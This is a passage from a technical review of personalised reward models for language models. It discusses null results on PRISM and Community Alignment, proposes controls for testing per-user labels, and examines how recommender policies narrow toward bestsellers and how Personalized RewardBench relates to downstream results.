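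The results for PReF and RBD on PRISM are compatible because PReF learned from the judgements of language models playing the participants, while RBD learned from the participants' own judgements. A language model told to play a person with certain views may express them more consistently than that person would.

RBD may also have missed real differences. It processes answers with a frozen reward model, and a reward model trained on pooled preferences may have discarded the details on which people disagree. Choosing only English-speaking users from Community Alignment probably removed some variation between countries. An average can hide a benefit to a few people, since a 10-point gain for one user in a hundred would raise overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Eldagla and colleagues accept that the data may contain weaker preferences or preferences encoded in another way.

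The null result is about using personal deviations to predict choices. Labels might still improve the shared part during training, as they did in the 70/30 example. RBD's shared part and an ordinary logistic regression without labels each use a single reward for everyone, but on one split of Community Alignment, RBD's shared part predicted 70.5% of choices and the regression 64.9%. On PRISM, the figures were 63.3% and 57.6%. The labels may have helped RBD by letting the deviations absorb some of the disagreement. However, the regression was more likely just too weakly regularised, since it did worse than the original reward model on PRISM. Training RBD again with shuffled labels would show whether the labels helped.

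### Controls for a personalised model

These studies suggest the following procedure for testing whether labels help:

1. *Equal data.* Make this a matched-information comparison, in which the pooled model also gets the new users' examples.
2. *Shared part only.* Remove the per-user terms from the finished model and measure accuracy again. Any gain that remains is not personal.
3. *Another user's label.* Predict each person's choices with someone else's reward. If accuracy doesn't fall, the per-user terms contain nothing specific to the person. To test the effect of labels on training as well, shuffle them and train the whole model again.
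4. *Planted differences.* Add differences of several sizes to the real data, starting with very small ones, to find out what the method could have detected.
5. *New users.* Repeat the comparison for people outside the training data, with different numbers of examples, and include zero.

The second and third controls take little compute because they need no further training, and they would have helped to interpret PReF's study with volunteers. The fourth matters most when the result is null. Studies should also report results separately for pairs that people agree on and pairs they disagree on, since the pets example shows how strongly the mix of pairs affects the size of the gain.

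### A personal scorer and an impersonal policy

Personalisation can also disappear during optimisation, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found with product recommenders in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. Their learned reward was a scorer that predicts a person's next purchase from their earlier ones. They froze the scorer and used it to train a small language model that had already learned to recommend items.

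The scorer had plenty of useful information about individuals and easily passed the second control. When it ranked beauty products directly for 15,750 users, it put 3,407 different items in first place. Its top ten included the person's next purchase for 6.95% of users, compared with 1.30% when everyone was given the same ranking, based on each item's average score.

The policy trained on its scores nevertheless became less varied:

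| Reward used for training | Beauty: different items ranked first | Beauty: purchase in top ten | Sports: different items ranked first | Sports: purchase in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Scorer's scores | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Each item's average score only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Scores minus item averages | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
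| The same, rescaled for each item | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

The last three rows show that the part of the score that is the same for everyone contributes to the narrowing. Random rewards left the variety almost unchanged, so further training alone was not enough to cause the narrowing. A KL penalty ten times as strong barely reduced it. The policy narrowed with all four kinds of scorer that Li and colleagues tried, on both sets of products and with two ways of encoding the items.

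For example, suppose a bestseller scores 5 for everyone, a tent scores 6 for campers and 1 for cooks, and a pan scores 1 for campers and 6 for cooks. The scorer ranks the tent first for campers and the pan first for cooks. But if the policy predicts the user's type with only 60% accuracy, the tent's expected score for someone who looks like a camper is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. That is below the bestseller's 5, so the policy recommends the bestseller. It would recommend the tent only if the probability that the user is a camper were above 80%.

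If half the users are campers and half are cooks, subtracting each item's average score gives the bestseller 0 and the tent 2.5 for campers and −2.5 for cooks. At 60% accuracy the tent's score averages 0.5, so the policy recommends it. The recommendations become more varied but not necessarily better. If the original scores measured what users valued, the change lowers the average true reward from 5 to 4.

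On Beauty, subtracting the averages increased the number of different items but slightly lowered the share of purchases in the top ten, while on Sports it raised both. The number of different items is therefore not a substitute for true reward. Overall accuracy can also hide losses for some users. Training on the scorer's scores hardly changed overall accuracy on Beauty, but for users whose next purchase was moderately popular, the share of hits fell by 9% to 56% across the four main settings.

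### Checking policies against each user's own criteria

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to measure personalisation in a way that predicts the results of optimisation. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's wishes, giving at least 4.84 out of 5 to those that covered the points and less than 1.5 to those that avoided them.

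The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time without any information about the user. If the answers differed only in personal appeal, its accuracy should have been close to 50%. Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes partly overlap with what everybody wants. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.30 to 4.55, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the right answers. High accuracy on this benchmark therefore partly reflects general quality, and the proper baseline for a model with user information is the same model without it.

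Adding a user's past questions to the input made existing reward models, which had never learned to use such information, less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when another model first turned the past questions into a list of the user's likely wishes.

For the downstream check, Ma and colleagues used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, with a small language model as the policy. A larger language model then judged each answer against the user's list of wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judged results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

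Six reward models are too few to establish a relationship, because a rank correlation across six models has a standard error of about 0.45 when no true relationship exists. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy figure comes from hundreds of pairs, but this makes each figure precise without increasing the number of models. The judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the answers in each pair were written to be clearly different, and answers from optimised policies may be harder to judge. The reward models in this check received no user profiles, so the check does not test whether user information leads to better policies.

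### Whose true reward, and who has a label

Experimenters should score a personalised policy by the true reward of the person it serves, so that each user has their own regret. They can then average regret over users and report the worst-served groups separately. A single gold reward model trained on pooled preferences is unsuitable for this because it will penalise answers that suit a minority. Bose and colleagues raise the same objection to language models as judges, and note that researchers working with an existing dataset usually can't ask its participants about new answers.

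The control with another user's label works for policies too. In the 70/30 example from the previous section, giving A to the majority and B to the minority is worth 0.7 more on average than always giving B. With the labels swapped, the majority gets B and the minority gets A, which is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 less than always giving B. Personalising with the wrong label can therefore be worse than not personalising.

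The test should also use only the labels that will be available when the model is deployed. An account number from the training data doesn't help with a new user, who has to answer some questions first. Poddar and colleagues imagine a short survey of two to eight questions. PReF performed as well with 15 well-chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones. But in RBD's tests, five or ten answers did not improve on the shared reward and may have made predictions slightly worse, so a system should keep using the shared reward until the personal one has proved better.

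People who use a service anonymously or skip the questions still get the shared reward. If only 40% of users in the 70/30 example can be identified and everyone else gets B, the average gain from personalisation falls from 0.7 to 0.28.
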